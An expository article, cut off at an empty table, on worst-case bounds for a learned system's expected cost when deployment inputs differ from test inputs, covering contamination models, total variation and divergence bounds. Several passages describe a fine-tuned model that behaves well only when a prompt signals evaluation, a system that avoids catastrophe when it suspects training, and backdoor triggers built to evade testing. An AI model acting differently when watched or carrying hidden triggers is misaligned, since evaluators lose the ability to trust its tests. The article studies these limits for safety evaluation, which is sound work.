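# Bounding the expected cost of a learned system when deployment inputs differ from test inputs

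## Test inputs, deployment inputs and expected cost

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to examples. Image classifiers, the perception software of driverless cars and large language models are all learned systems. Developers test such a system on a sample of inputs before release, but after release it receives other inputs from users and its surroundings. Distributional robustness concerns what one can guarantee when these two sources of input differ. It centres on a bound on expected cost, a number that the system's average cost in use will not exceed as long as the inputs follow some distribution within a stated set.

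Deployment inputs often differ from test inputs. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution, which engineers call the closed-world assumption. A road vehicle violates this assumption when the weather is worse than its designers expected. For language models the gap can be even wider. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to distinguish evaluation transcripts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38% of the real conversations.

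### Definitions

Let x stand for one input, meaning everything outside the system that its behaviour depends on. For a chat model, this is the whole conversation so far, and for a software agent it also includes the files and tool results the agent works with. The cost c(x) measures how bad the system's behaviour on x is, with zero meaning harmless. If the system picks its outputs at random, as language models usually do, c(x) is the average cost over those outputs.

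A probability distribution P gives each input a probability P(x). The expected cost under P weights every cost by the probability of its input:

C(P) = Σ P(x) · c(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs (for continuous inputs an integral takes its place). If a system has cost 20 on a tenth of its inputs and cost 0 on the rest, its expected cost is 2. From here on P is the test distribution, the one that supplies the evaluation inputs, and Q is the deployment distribution, the one that supplies the inputs in use. An evaluator can measure something close to C(P) and wants to know C(Q).

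The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that it can produce. More precisely, a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability (Chen and Xia, 2026, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*). This is a weak condition, because an input with a probability of one in a trillion meets it, even though a realistic test almost certainly won't include that input.

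The supremum of the cost, written sup c, is the least upper bound of c(x) over all allowed inputs x. If some input has the largest cost, the supremum is that cost. Sometimes no input reaches the supremum. For example, if longer and longer inputs have costs 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the supremum is 1 although no input has a cost of 1. If costs grow without limit, the supremum is infinite.

The ambiguity set A is the set of deployment distributions that a claimed bound covers. The worst-case expected cost is the supremum of C(Q) over every Q in A. If A contains only P, this equals the expected test cost. If A contains every distribution on the allowed inputs, it equals sup c, because a distribution can place all its probability on an input whose cost is equal or arbitrarily close to sup c.

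As Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, these choices correspond to established branches of optimisation. Stochastic programming minimises expected cost under one known distribution. Robust optimisation drops probabilities and chooses the decision with the lowest cost on its worst input. Distributionally robust optimisation lies between the two and chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under its worst distribution in an ambiguity set. An evaluator with a finished system only has to find that worst distribution, because the decision is already made.

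### What a test average estimates

Suppose that an evaluator draws n inputs independently from P and averages the costs recorded on them. Each recorded cost has expected value C(P), so the average does too, for any n. Because the draws are independent, the variance of the average is the variance of a single cost divided by n. The average therefore converges to C(P) as n grows.

When the deployment inputs come from Q, the argument fails at its opening step. The recorded costs still have expected value C(P), and C(P) is no longer the quantity of interest. The later steps go through as before, which is why a larger test does not help: it estimates the expected cost under P ever more precisely. The remaining error is

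C(Q) − C(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · c(x)

and n does not appear in it. The error is large when deployment favours inputs on which the system is costly.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. They take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off at a user's message and let the new model write the next reply. They then compare the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations missed the later rates by an average factor of 1.75, and forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, missed by a factor of 2.44. For the GPT-5.4 release, the largest miss was for cases where the model used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was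 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the test and production environments, and much less to a change in what users wrote, which is a good reason to count the environment as part of the input.

### How deployment inputs can differ

Sometimes deployment has the same kinds of input as testing, but in different proportions. For example, a company might test a sentiment classifier on posts from one social media platform and then use it on another. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on both platforms, while the mix of posts may differ. Suppose the classifier has cost 1 on plain posts and cost 5 on ironic ones. Its expected cost is then 1.4 on a platform with 10% irony and 3 on a platform with 50% irony. An evaluator who knows the new mix can compute the second figure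 from the old test results by weighting each result by the density ratio, which is how many times more likely that input is in deployment than in testing.

Test results cannot be reweighted to cover inputs that testing could not produce. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. If P gives the sign probability zero, there is no test result to reweight, and the density ratio has no finite value. A rare European sign that occurs in only a few training images is an intermediate case. It lies within the support of P, so reweighting could in principle account for a rise in its frequency. But a test set of ordinary size may well contain no example of it, and then the evaluator knows as little about its cost as about the Chinese sign's.

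The right answer to the same input can also change. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* gives another example: whether an article counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is. A classifier moved to a newspaper in another country may see identical articles and give identical answers, but some answers that were right are now wrong. The formulas cover this case if x stands for the input together with its right answer. P and Q then describe how often each such pair occurs, and when the right answer to an input changes, the pair with the new answer becomes more frequent, perhaps starting from zero.

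Researchers usually call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the answers concept shift, but the distinction is not always clear. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when deployment produces inputs outside the support of P. P determines the probability of an answer given an input only for inputs within its support. For other inputs, any value is consistent with P, so there is no fact about what the answer used to be and no way to measure whether it has changed.

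A real event can also change how often familiar inputs appear and introduce new ones at the same time. When a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night, dark scenes become more frequent, and some scenes are ones that no daytime camera recorded. Williams and colleagues mention new third-party tools, world events and the seasons as reasons that chat model use drifts. Any of these could bring both unfamiliar requests and a different mix of familiar ones.

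### A running example

Consider a system that fails on one test input in a million, with a cost of 1,000,000 for each failure and 0 otherwise. Its expected test cost is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1.

Even with no change of distribution, this expected cost is hard to measure. A test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including a failure. The average cost will almost certainly be 0, but a single failure would raise it to 100. A test of a million inputs still has about a 37% chance of including no failures. The standard deviation of a single cost is about 1,000, so the average over a million inputs has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the expected cost itself. Reducing that to 0.1 takes a hundred million inputs.

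Suppose the deployment distribution Q differs from the test distribution P. If the system fails on a fraction q of deployment inputs, its expected cost in use is 1,000,000 × q. This is 100 at one failure in ten thousand and 10,000 at one in a hundred. An expected test cost of exactly 1 rules out none of these values, but an assumption about how far Q can depart from P could.

### Three claims about safety

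An evaluator who calls a system safe might mean that its average cost is low, that it seldom fails, or that it never fails catastrophically on any input. These claims are easy to confuse in the running example, where the average cost is the failure probability times a million. In general, one can be true when another is false. A system that makes a mistake of cost 10 on every hundredth input has an average cost of only 0.1, though it fails often. If another system fails only once in a million inputs, but at a cost of a billion, its average cost is 1,000.

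By Markov's inequality, the probability that the cost reaches a level t is at most C(P)/t, so a low average cost limits how often large costs occur. With an average of 1, costs of a million or more can occur on at most one input in a million, and the running example reaches this limit exactly. If c(x) is at most t on every allowed input, the expected cost is at most t under every distribution on those inputs. Of the three claims, only the one about all inputs does not depend on a distribution, so it still holds when P changes to Q.

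The bound still needs a list of allowed inputs. Safety engineers call this list the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which they offer any assurance. For a car designed for European roads, the domain includes rare European traffic signs but not Chinese ones.

Ordinary testing speaks to average cost and to failure probability. Before analysing the GPT-5.4 results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit was consistent with it. This is a claim about probability. The system in the running example fails thirty times less often than that threshold and would satisfy it. They are candid about the limit and observe that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance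 that it stays hidden is about 90%.)

Language models add a further difficulty because small changes in wording can change their behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that rewriting could shift the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. A low failure rate on one phrasing is therefore weak evidence about another, and a claim about every input has to cover every phrasing and every output the model might produce in reply. Whether such a strong claim is needed depends on whether a single failure would be acceptable.

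### Origins of the worst-case approach

Abraham Wald introduced to statistics the practice of judging a procedure by its worst case. Harold Freeman's *Abraham Wald* (2008), in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, traces it to a 1939 paper that proposed minimising the maximum risk, and mentions a disagreement over how much Wald owed to John von Neumann's work on games. Risk here already meant an expected loss that depends on an unknown distribution. Economists call the rule maximin because they count payoffs rather than losses. In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, Wald (1942) considered averaging the risk over the possible distributions, weighted by how plausible each one seems. He doubted that anyone could construct such weights meaningfully, and defined the best procedure as the one whose largest risk is smallest.

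Peter Huber introduced his contamination model in 1964. He wanted to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when a share ε of the observations came from an unknown distribution, for example because of gross recording errors. The sample mean is a poor estimator in this setting because a single extreme value can shift it by any amount. Huber proposed an estimator that penalises small deviations by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, which reduces the influence of outliers. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, still define the task as recovering the parameter of the clean distribution from partly contaminated observations.

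Researchers in imprecise probability developed a similar idea by studying belief. They represent an uncertain opinion as a set of distributions, called a credal set, and define the upper expectation as the largest expected value over that set. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* that this is the worst-case expected cost, with the credal set as the ambiguity set.

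Distributionally robust optimisation developed in operations research. Kuhn and colleagues report that it is usually traced to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. They also connect the field with ambiguity aversion in economics. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds.

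Huber's formula can also describe deployment. In Huber's original problem, the data are already contaminated when the statistician receives them. In deployment, the test data are clean, but a share ε of future inputs may come from an arbitrary distribution R, so that Q = (1−ε)P + εR. Chen, Berrett and colleagues use the model this way. Both problems can occur together, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) covers the case where contamination first corrupts the training distribution and a further shift then separates the training sample from the test distribution.

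*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each of its two problems as a game against nature, with the moves in a different order. In robust statistics, nature corrupts the data first. The statistician sees the result and can try to undo the damage, so the field tends to be optimistic and to discount observations that look wrong. In distributionally robust optimization, nature moves after the decision, when it is too late to correct anything, so the decision has to allow for the worst distribution in the set. Suppose that a test of a million inputs turns up one failure, with a cost of 1,000,000. It would be reasonable to discard that value if it were a recording error. But if the cost is real, it is the test's only evidence of danger, and an evaluator who trimmed it as an outlier would report an average cost of zero.

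## The bound when a small share of inputs is arbitrary

Suppose an evaluator trusts the test distribution P for most deployment inputs but not all. Huber's contamination model writes the deployment distribution as Q = (1−ε)P + εR, where ε is the share of untrusted inputs and R can be any distribution over allowed inputs. The ambiguity set contains every Q of this form, and its worst-case expected cost depends only on ε, the expected test cost and the supremum of the cost over allowed inputs.

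### Deriving the formula

Start with one particular R. Each input x has deployment probability Q(x) = (1−ε)P(x) + εR(x). Multiplying both sides by c(x) and summing over all inputs gives

C(Q) = (1−ε) · C(P) + ε · C(R)

The evaluator has already fixed P and ε, so only C(R) can vary. An average cannot exceed the supremum of the values that go into it, which means that C(R) is at most sup c. For every R, then,

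C(Q) ≤ (1−ε) · C(P) + ε · sup c

The right-hand side is a valid bound, but so far a smaller number might be valid too. To rule this out, let x* be an input with the largest cost and let R produce x* every time. Then C(R) = c(x*) = sup c, and the two sides are equal. If no input reaches the supremum, pick a small number d and an input whose cost is above sup c − d. An R that always produces this input brings C(Q) to within ε · d of the bound, and d can be as small as one likes. No smaller number is valid for every R, so

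worst-case expected cost = (1−ε) · C(P) + ε · sup c

Chen and colleagues prove the formula in the same way and describe it as a mean plus a supremum. They also identify the worst R. It puts all its probability on the costliest input, or spreads it in any way over several inputs that share the largest cost. If no costliest input exists, some choices of R come as close to the bound as one likes, but none reaches it. (If costs can grow without limit, the bound is infinite for any ε above zero.)

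The bound also equals C(P) + ε · (sup c − C(P)), where C(P) is the expected test cost. The difference in brackets is never negative, so the bound never decreases as ε grows. A bound computed for ε = 0.01 therefore also holds if the true share of contaminated inputs is smaller.

Chen and colleagues show that Q belongs to the set exactly when it gives every group of inputs at least 1−ε times its test probability. With ε = 0.01, if half of the test inputs are in English, at least 49.5% of the deployment inputs must be too. No fixed factor limits how much a group's probability can grow. A kind of input that never occurs in testing can make up as much as 1% of deployment, even though its density ratio is infinite.

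The earlier sentiment classifier has cost 1 on plain posts and 5 on ironic ones. When it moves to the more ironic platform, the share of plain posts falls from 90% to 50%. This is five ninths of the old share, so ε has to be at least 4/9. With ε = 4/9 the bound is 5/9 × 1.4 + 4/9 × 5 = 3, which equals the classifier's expected cost on the new platform. The worst R here consists only of ironic posts. ε grows quickly when familiar inputs change their proportions. An ε of 1% describes a deployment that closely resembles the test apart from a few foreign inputs.

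### The running example

The system in the running example has an expected test cost of 1 and a largest cost of 1,000,000. If ε = 0.01, the bound is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.99

or about 10,001. The worst-case tail term, ε · sup c, accounts for 10,000 of this.

Now suppose the developers find and fix every failure that inputs from P can cause. The expected test cost drops to 0, but the supremum stays at 1,000,000 because some allowed input outside the tests could still cause a failure. The bound falls only from about 10,001 to 10,000, or about 0.01%. The next table repeats the calculation for other contamination levels.

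| Contamination level ε | Tail term | Bound | Bound after fixing every failure under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 101 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | about 10,001 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | about 100,001 | 100,000 |

The tail term is larger than the rest of the bound once ε exceeds roughly C(P)/sup c. In the running example this threshold is one in a million, which is also the failure rate in testing. The threshold is lower for a system that does better in tests. If the system failed on one test input in a billion, the threshold would be one in a billion.

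The figure of 10,001 is the average cost if every contaminated input causes a failure, not a forecast of the actual cost. If only one in ten causes a failure, the average is about 1,001.

### Why no test removes the tail term

Good test results cannot justify a smaller bound if the evaluator has no other information. To prove this, consider two systems, A and B, that respond identically to every allowed input except one, z, which P never produces. On z, system A has cost 0 and system B has cost 1,000,000. For simplicity, suppose that both have cost 0 on every other input.

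The evaluator draws inputs from P, runs the system on them and records what happens. Because z never comes up, A and B produce the same record (or, if their outputs are random, the same records with the same probabilities). Any rule that computes a bound from the record therefore gives the same bound for both. If R always produces z and ε = 0.01, B has an expected deployment cost of 10,000. A rule whose bounds are valid for B must give a bound of at least 10,000 for both systems, even though A never does any harm.

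This argument holds for any number of tests and any statistic the evaluator computes from them. It also applies to a rule that only has to be right with 95% confidence, because the rule gives a bound of at least 10,000 for A exactly as often as it does for B. In general, if the failure on z has cost M, a bound valid for both systems must be at least (1−ε) · C(P) + ε · M.

The value used for sup c in the formula therefore has to be the largest cost that the evaluator cannot rule out. System A's supremum is 0, and someone who knew this could claim a bound of 0, but an evaluator with only test results doesn't know it.

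Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches the same point by studying alignment, or whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. Santos-Grueiro calls a hypothesis about a system's alignment verifiable only if no rival hypothesis would give the evaluator's data the same distribution. If a rival does, no decision rule that uses only observed behaviour can distinguish the two. To illustrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. The resulting model complied when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently in contexts that meant the same thing without the explicit signal.

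Santos-Grueiro still sees uses for behavioural tests, which can find concrete failures, measure robustness to known changes and give evidence that certain behaviours do not occur under the tested conditions. In the bound, the evaluator learns about C(P) from these tests. An evaluator who can inspect the system's internals, or who knows of a physical limit on the damage it can do, has other evidence and might be able to tell A from B.

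A pair like A and B is easy to build. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes two models that differ only in the weight they give to one input feature, which is zero in every input the test distribution can produce. The two models therefore made identical predictions in testing, and their accuracy, calibration error and conformal scores (a measure of how unusual each prediction is) also matched. When the feature became active in deployment, their accuracies diverged, ranging from 0.82 to 0.41.

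The example requires the feature to be exactly zero throughout testing. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, this is natural for a word that the test texts never contain, or for a backdoor trigger, a hidden signal that changes a model's behaviour. Features of continuous inputs such as camera images are seldom exactly zero, so for those it is more realistic to give the bad input a small test probability.

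### When the tests could have found the failure

Let η be the probability that a single test input is z. The evaluator draws n inputs independently, and the probability that all of them miss z is

(1−η)^n

which is close to e^(−nη) when η is small. If the tests do miss z, the records for A and B are the same as before. For example, suppose η is one in a billion and the evaluator runs a million tests. They miss z with a probability of 99.9%. The failure adds only 0.001 to system B's expected test cost, but it adds 10,000 to the worst-case expected cost at ε = 0.01.

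If the evaluator leaves out the tail term whenever the record is clean, the answer for system B is wrong every time the tests miss z. Keeping the chance of this to at most 5% requires (1−η)^n to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/η tests, or three billion in the example. This is not much help in practice because the evaluator doesn't know η. Whatever the number of tests, there could be a bad input with a probability far below 1/n.

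*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a less extreme case, in which one test input in a thousand triggers the unsafe behaviour. The first such input arrives after 1,000 tests on average, but a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 2,996 tests, and a 99% chance requires 4,606. For much rarer failures, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that even billions of samples might contain no input on which a model behaves catastrophically.

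The same reasoning limits how accurately anyone can estimate the deployment cost. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves differently on a set of trigger inputs. The triggers make up at most a share η of test inputs and at least a share ε of deployment inputs, and the average cost on them differs by L from the average cost on other inputs. Then for any method of estimation, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

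(ε · L / 4) · (1−η)^n

A single test reveals a difference between the models with probability at most η, so after n independent tests the distributions of the two records still overlap by at least (1−η)^n. A record that either model could have produced leads to the same estimate for both, but their expected deployment costs differ by at least ε · L, so the estimate cannot be close to both costs. With L = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01, η = 10⁻⁹ and n = 1,000,000, the error is at least about 2,500.

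Srivastava's examples of triggers are ordinary. A car maker might test a driverless car on a dataset with hardly any snow, and then a customer in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip. A benchmark for a language model might contain very few toxic prompts, although some users write little else. In these cases η is small but triggers make up a large share of deployment inputs, even though no one is acting maliciously.

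So far the evaluator has drawn test inputs at random. A red team, a group that looks for inputs on which a system fails, instead uses earlier responses to choose each new input. Srivastava shows that choosing inputs this way does not always help. If the bad inputs are scattered so irregularly that the response to one input reveals nothing about the others, every input the red team tries has the same probability η of being bad, however the team chooses it. The probability of finding a bad input in n attempts is then at most nη.

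In this case, Srivastava's lower limit on the error is only (η · L / 4) · (1−nη), with η in place of ε, because scattered inputs make up, on average, a share η of any deployment distribution fixed beforehand. But the contamination bound covers every R, including one that produces only these bad inputs, so the difference in worst-case expected cost is still about ε · L. Real failures probably have more pattern than this construction allows, which would explain why red teams find some of them.

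Srivastava describes a way in which deployment could concentrate on inputs that no tester can find. Each input is a pair of strings, and the model misbehaves only if a certain function turns the second string into the first. Only someone with a secret key can reverse this function in a feasible time. If both strings have k bits, a random pair is bad with probability 2^(−k), which is below one in 10^30 for k = 100. Someone with the key can take any first string, compute a matching second one, and send the model only bad pairs. The construction depends on the function being hidden inside the model, because testers who could compute it could make bad pairs by choosing the second string and computing the first from it.

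### Whether an arbitrary R is too pessimistic

The worst R always produces the highest-cost input, and few people would expect 1% of a product's traffic to consist of that input. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, discuss this criticism of distributionally robust optimisation in general. For many popular ambiguity sets, the worst distribution puts all its probability on a few points (just two in Scarf's stock-ordering problem), even though the true distribution may be continuous. Decisions that guard against such distributions are often too cautious because they protect against scenarios that seldom occur.

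Part of this criticism is weaker here than it seems. R does not have to repeat a single input to reach the bound, since any mixture of inputs with the largest cost will do. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all contaminated inputs cause the worst failure. This assumption is poor for unfamiliar inputs that arrive by chance, but better for inputs that people choose for their effect. The Alignment Research Center warns that users may search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the developers used in their own search. Anyone who finds such an input can easily send it many times. The same document considers a system that avoids catastrophic behaviour when it suspects that it is in training. Such a system would fail mainly on inputs outside the tests.

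An evaluator who still finds an arbitrary R unrealistic can restrict it. Let S be a smaller set of distributions that R may come from. The derivation goes through as before, except that the supremum of the cost gives way to the largest expected cost under any distribution in S:

worst-case expected cost = (1−ε) · C(P) + ε · (largest C(R) for R in S)

Tsang and Shehadeh study a model of this form as a compromise between trusting the data and preparing for the worst. In their model, the weight that replaces ε sets the degree of caution. Chen and colleagues contrast this weight with Huber's ε, which appears in the same formula but represents an actual share of contaminated inputs.

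Restricting R can greatly shrink the tail term. Suppose the developers of a driverless car believe that all unfamiliar inputs will come from snow, fog or tunnels. They test the car in each condition and find average costs of 40, 25 and 10. Any mixture of the three has an average cost of at most 40, so at ε = 0.01 the tail term is 0.4 rather than 10,000. Testing made this reduction possible by measuring the cost in each condition, but it gave no reason to believe that the list of conditions was complete.

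The developers might concede that the list could be incomplete, and assume that it covers nine tenths of the contaminated inputs. Using the test cost from the running example, the bound becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.009 × 40 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,001.35

The unlisted inputs are now only one in a thousand, and they still contribute 1,000 of the total.

A restriction can be subtler than a list. *Online Learning 2* considers a learner that must choose between experts, some of whose advice may be catastrophic. The learner guesses a distribution of risky inputs, and the analysis assumes that this guess contains a grain of truth, with a known constant measuring how much. To illustrate this kind of assumption, suppose the guess gives every input at least one hundredth of the probability that R gives it. Since costs are never negative, the expected cost under R is then at most a hundred times the expected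 cost under the guess. If the system fails on one guessed input in 100,000, its expected cost under the guess is 10, so C(R) is at most 1,000 and the tail term at most 10. But if R can produce an input to which the guess gives zero probability, no positive constant is small enough and this bound on C(R) disappears.

Chen and colleagues restrict R to a bulk set, a region that contains most of the training distribution. They can certify with high confidence how much of the training distribution's probability the region holds, because the training data come from that distribution. The data do not show how much of R lies outside the region. Chen and colleagues cover the remainder with an additional term, which requires an assumption about how large the costs in deployment can be. They acknowledge that the training sample alone generally does not reveal the quantities in that term.

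The objection is therefore right that an arbitrary R is often unrealistic, and an evaluator with good reasons to restrict R should do so. Those reasons must concern the inputs the system will receive in deployment, so passing its tests on P is not enough. For example, an input filter might block everything outside a known format, or the evaluator might have a record of what a similar product received over several years.

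### Whether the bound can rank systems

The bound may not help a developer choose between two systems. If both have the same largest cost, they have the same tail term, and their bounds differ by 1−ε times the difference between their expected test costs. The bound therefore ranks them in the same order as an ordinary test would, but makes them look almost equal. With a tail term of 10,000, for example, a flawless test record lowers a bound of 10,001 only to 10,000.

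This can hide important differences between systems. Suppose one system fails on half of all unfamiliar inputs and another on one in a thousand. At ε = 0.01, their expected costs from these inputs are 5,000 and 10, but the tail term is 10,000 for both because the bound uses each system's own worst R, and each system fails on some input. If the developer can say what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, comparing the systems on samples of them makes more sense. That comparison would hold for the sampled distribution but might not hold for others.

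The bound does rank systems when they differ in the worst thing they can do. Consider two software agents that make payments. The first can transfer up to 1,000,000 and sends the full amount to the wrong account on one test input in a million, so it is the system in the running example. The second works from an account that never holds more than 10,000. It loses this sum on one test input in a thousand, which gives it an expected test cost of 10. By the test results, the second agent is ten times worse. At ε = 0.01, its bound is

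0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 109.9

compared with about 10,001 for the first. The order of the two bounds changes at a contamination level of about nine in a million. Below it the first agent has the lower bound, and above it the second does. A developer can therefore make the choice without an exact value for ε, by asking only whether it is likely to exceed that level.

In optimisation, this is the formula's purpose. Chen and colleagues write the cost as a function of both the decision and the outcome, so each decision has its own supremum. In one of their experiments, a seller orders stock before knowing the demand, and each unsold unit costs 3 while each missing unit costs 8. If demand for an item can be anywhere from 0 to 100, the supremum is 320 for an order of 60 units and 240 for an order of 80.

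The experiment used five items and heavy-tailed demand. They drew 10% or 20% of the test cases from a separate distribution with much higher demand to imitate sudden surges. They chose orders by minimising the mean-plus-supremum formula over a bulk set and compared the results with four other robust methods. Under contamination, the formula gave the best trade-off between the average cost and its variability. Without contamination, large values of ε made the orders too cautious, but with a well-chosen ε the formula did about as well as the best of the other methods. The result is relevant to pessimism as well as ranking, because planning for the worst case improved outcomes on surges that were far from the worst possible.

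For a learned system, the hard part is showing that one supremum is lower than another. Test results can't show this, for the same reason they couldn't separate A from B. The second payment agent has a smaller bound because its account balance limits the loss whatever the agent does. If the developer had instead argued that the agent never tried to send more than 10,000 in testing, the agent's tail term would have to be the same as the first agent's.

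## How other measures of distribution shift treat unseen failures

The contamination bound contains the supremum of the cost because R may consist entirely of inputs that P never produces. Researchers have defined many other ambiguity sets around a test distribution, and some give a worst-case expected cost far below the tail term. These bounds replace the supremum with an assumption that either excludes unseen inputs or limits how many there can be. The smaller number supports a safety claim only if someone can justify that assumption for the deployment.

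### Reverse contamination

Huber's model adds unknown inputs to the test distribution. Reverse contamination swaps the roles of P and Q:

P = (1−ε)Q + εR

Now the test distribution is the mixture, and deployment inputs come from only part of it. For example, a company might test a product on customers from five countries and then sell it in only four of them.

Since εR(x) is never negative, (1−ε)Q(x) is at most P(x), so the density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/(1−ε). Conversely, if Q stays within this limit, P − (1−ε)Q is never negative and sums to ε, so it can serve as εR. With ε = 0.01, no input can become more than about 1.01 times as likely as it was in testing, and an input with P(x) = 0 still has probability zero under Q.

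The worst Q removes the share ε of test inputs with the lowest costs and scales up the probability of the rest. As Chen and colleagues note, the worst-case expected cost is then a conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst 1−ε fraction of test inputs. For ε = 0.01, this average covers the worst 99% of inputs, so it is close to the ordinary average. In the running example, every removed input has cost 0, so the same total cost is spread over 99% of the inputs, which gives 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

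Here the limit on the density ratio takes the place of the supremum, and a looser limit gives a larger bound. With ε = 0.8, the deployment inputs can be any subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the test inputs, and the bound for the running example is 5 even if nobody knows which subgroup it will be. With ε = 0.99 the bound is 100, and it reaches 1,000,000 only when Q can consist entirely of the one test input in a million that fails.

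### Total variation

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs. If it is 0.01, no group of inputs gains or loses more than one percentage point of the total. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected cost within total variation distance r is

r · sup c + (1−r) · (average cost over the worst 1−r fraction of test cases)

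The worst Q moves a share r of the probability from the least costly test inputs to the costliest allowed input. Chen and colleagues describe this as a combination of two contamination models, reverse contamination, which deletes harmless inputs, and Huber's model, which adds harmful ones. Total variation permits both changes. The total variation set of radius ε contains both contamination sets of level ε, so its bound is at least as large as either of theirs.

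The total variation bound is only slightly larger than Huber's contamination bound, though. The second term in its formula is the part of the expected test cost that comes from the worst 1−r fraction of cases, so it cannot exceed C(P). The total variation bound is therefore at most C(P) + r · sup c. The contamination bound with ε = r is only r · C(P) lower than this. In the running example, with r = 0.01, the two values are 10,001 and 10,000.99.

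Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature studies a restricted version of the set, in which Q may produce only inputs that P can produce. The supremum in the formula then becomes the essential supremum under P, the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability zero in testing. Both versions give the same bound for the running example because P does produce failures, though rarely, but they give very different bounds for a system that never fails on P.

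### Divergences built from the density ratio

Chi-squared divergence, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and Hellinger distance all come from one recipe. It applies a convex function φ to the density ratio of each input and averages the results over P:

D(Q, P) = Σ P(x) · φ(Q(x)/P(x))

The function φ is zero when the ratio is 1, so inputs whose probability has not changed add nothing to the divergence. The choice of φ determines how much weight a large ratio gets.

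For chi-squared divergence, φ(s) = (s−1)². Kuhn and colleagues show that this divergence is also the largest value, over all bounded functions of the input, of a simple fraction: the squared difference between the function's averages under Q and under P, divided by its variance under P. If the cost is one of those functions and the divergence is at most r, the squared difference between C(Q) and C(P) cannot exceed r times the variance of the cost. Taking the square root gives

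C(Q) ≤ C(P) + √(r · variance of the cost under P)

The bound uses the variance under P instead of the supremum. In the running example, a single cost has a standard deviation of about 1,000, so for r = 0.01 the bound is 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101. When r is large, the formula can overstate the worst case, because reaching the bound would require a Q with negative probabilities. Here the required Q lowers the probability of each harmless input by only about 0.01%, so 101 is exact up to rounding.

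KL divergence uses φ(s) = s · ln s − s + 1. Once the terms that cancel have dropped out, this is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over deployment inputs. Its worst-case expected cost is the smallest value, over all positive numbers λ, of

λ · r + λ · ln(average of e^(c(x)/λ) under P)

The worst Q multiplies each P(x) by a factor proportional to e^(c(x)/λ), which makes costly inputs more likely. For the running example with r = 0.01, the best λ is about 136,000. The first term is then about 1,358 and the second about 214, which gives a bound of about 1,572. The average of the exponential replaces the supremum, and it can be infinite if very large costs are not rare enough.

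The KL bound is larger than the chi-squared bound because KL divergence penalises a large density ratio less. Suppose the failures have probability p under the test distribution and Q makes them t times as likely. For large t, this adds about p · t² to the chi-squared divergence but about p · t · (ln t − 1) to the KL divergence. If p is one in a million, limiting the divergence to 0.01 allows t to reach 101 for chi-squared and 1,572 for KL.

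Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities. Its square is

H² = ½ Σ (√Q(x) − √P(x))²

and H lies between 0 and 1. (Some authors leave out the ½, which changes the scale.) Applying the general duality theorem that Kuhn and colleagues prove for this whole family, one finds that the worst-case expected cost is the smallest value, over all numbers s no lower than sup c, of

s − (1−H²)² / (average of 1/(s − c(x)) under P)

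In the running example with H = 0.1, the minimum is about 20,180, reached when s is about 1,007,000. The supremum is still in the formula as the lowest value s can take.

### The running example under each measure

Since the cost is either 0 or 1,000,000, every bound equals a million times q, the largest failure rate under Q that the ambiguity set allows. Readers can check each entry in the table by finding q when the failure rate under P is one in a million.

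| Ambiguity set | Radius | Worst-case expected cost | What takes the place of the supremum |
|---|---|---|---|
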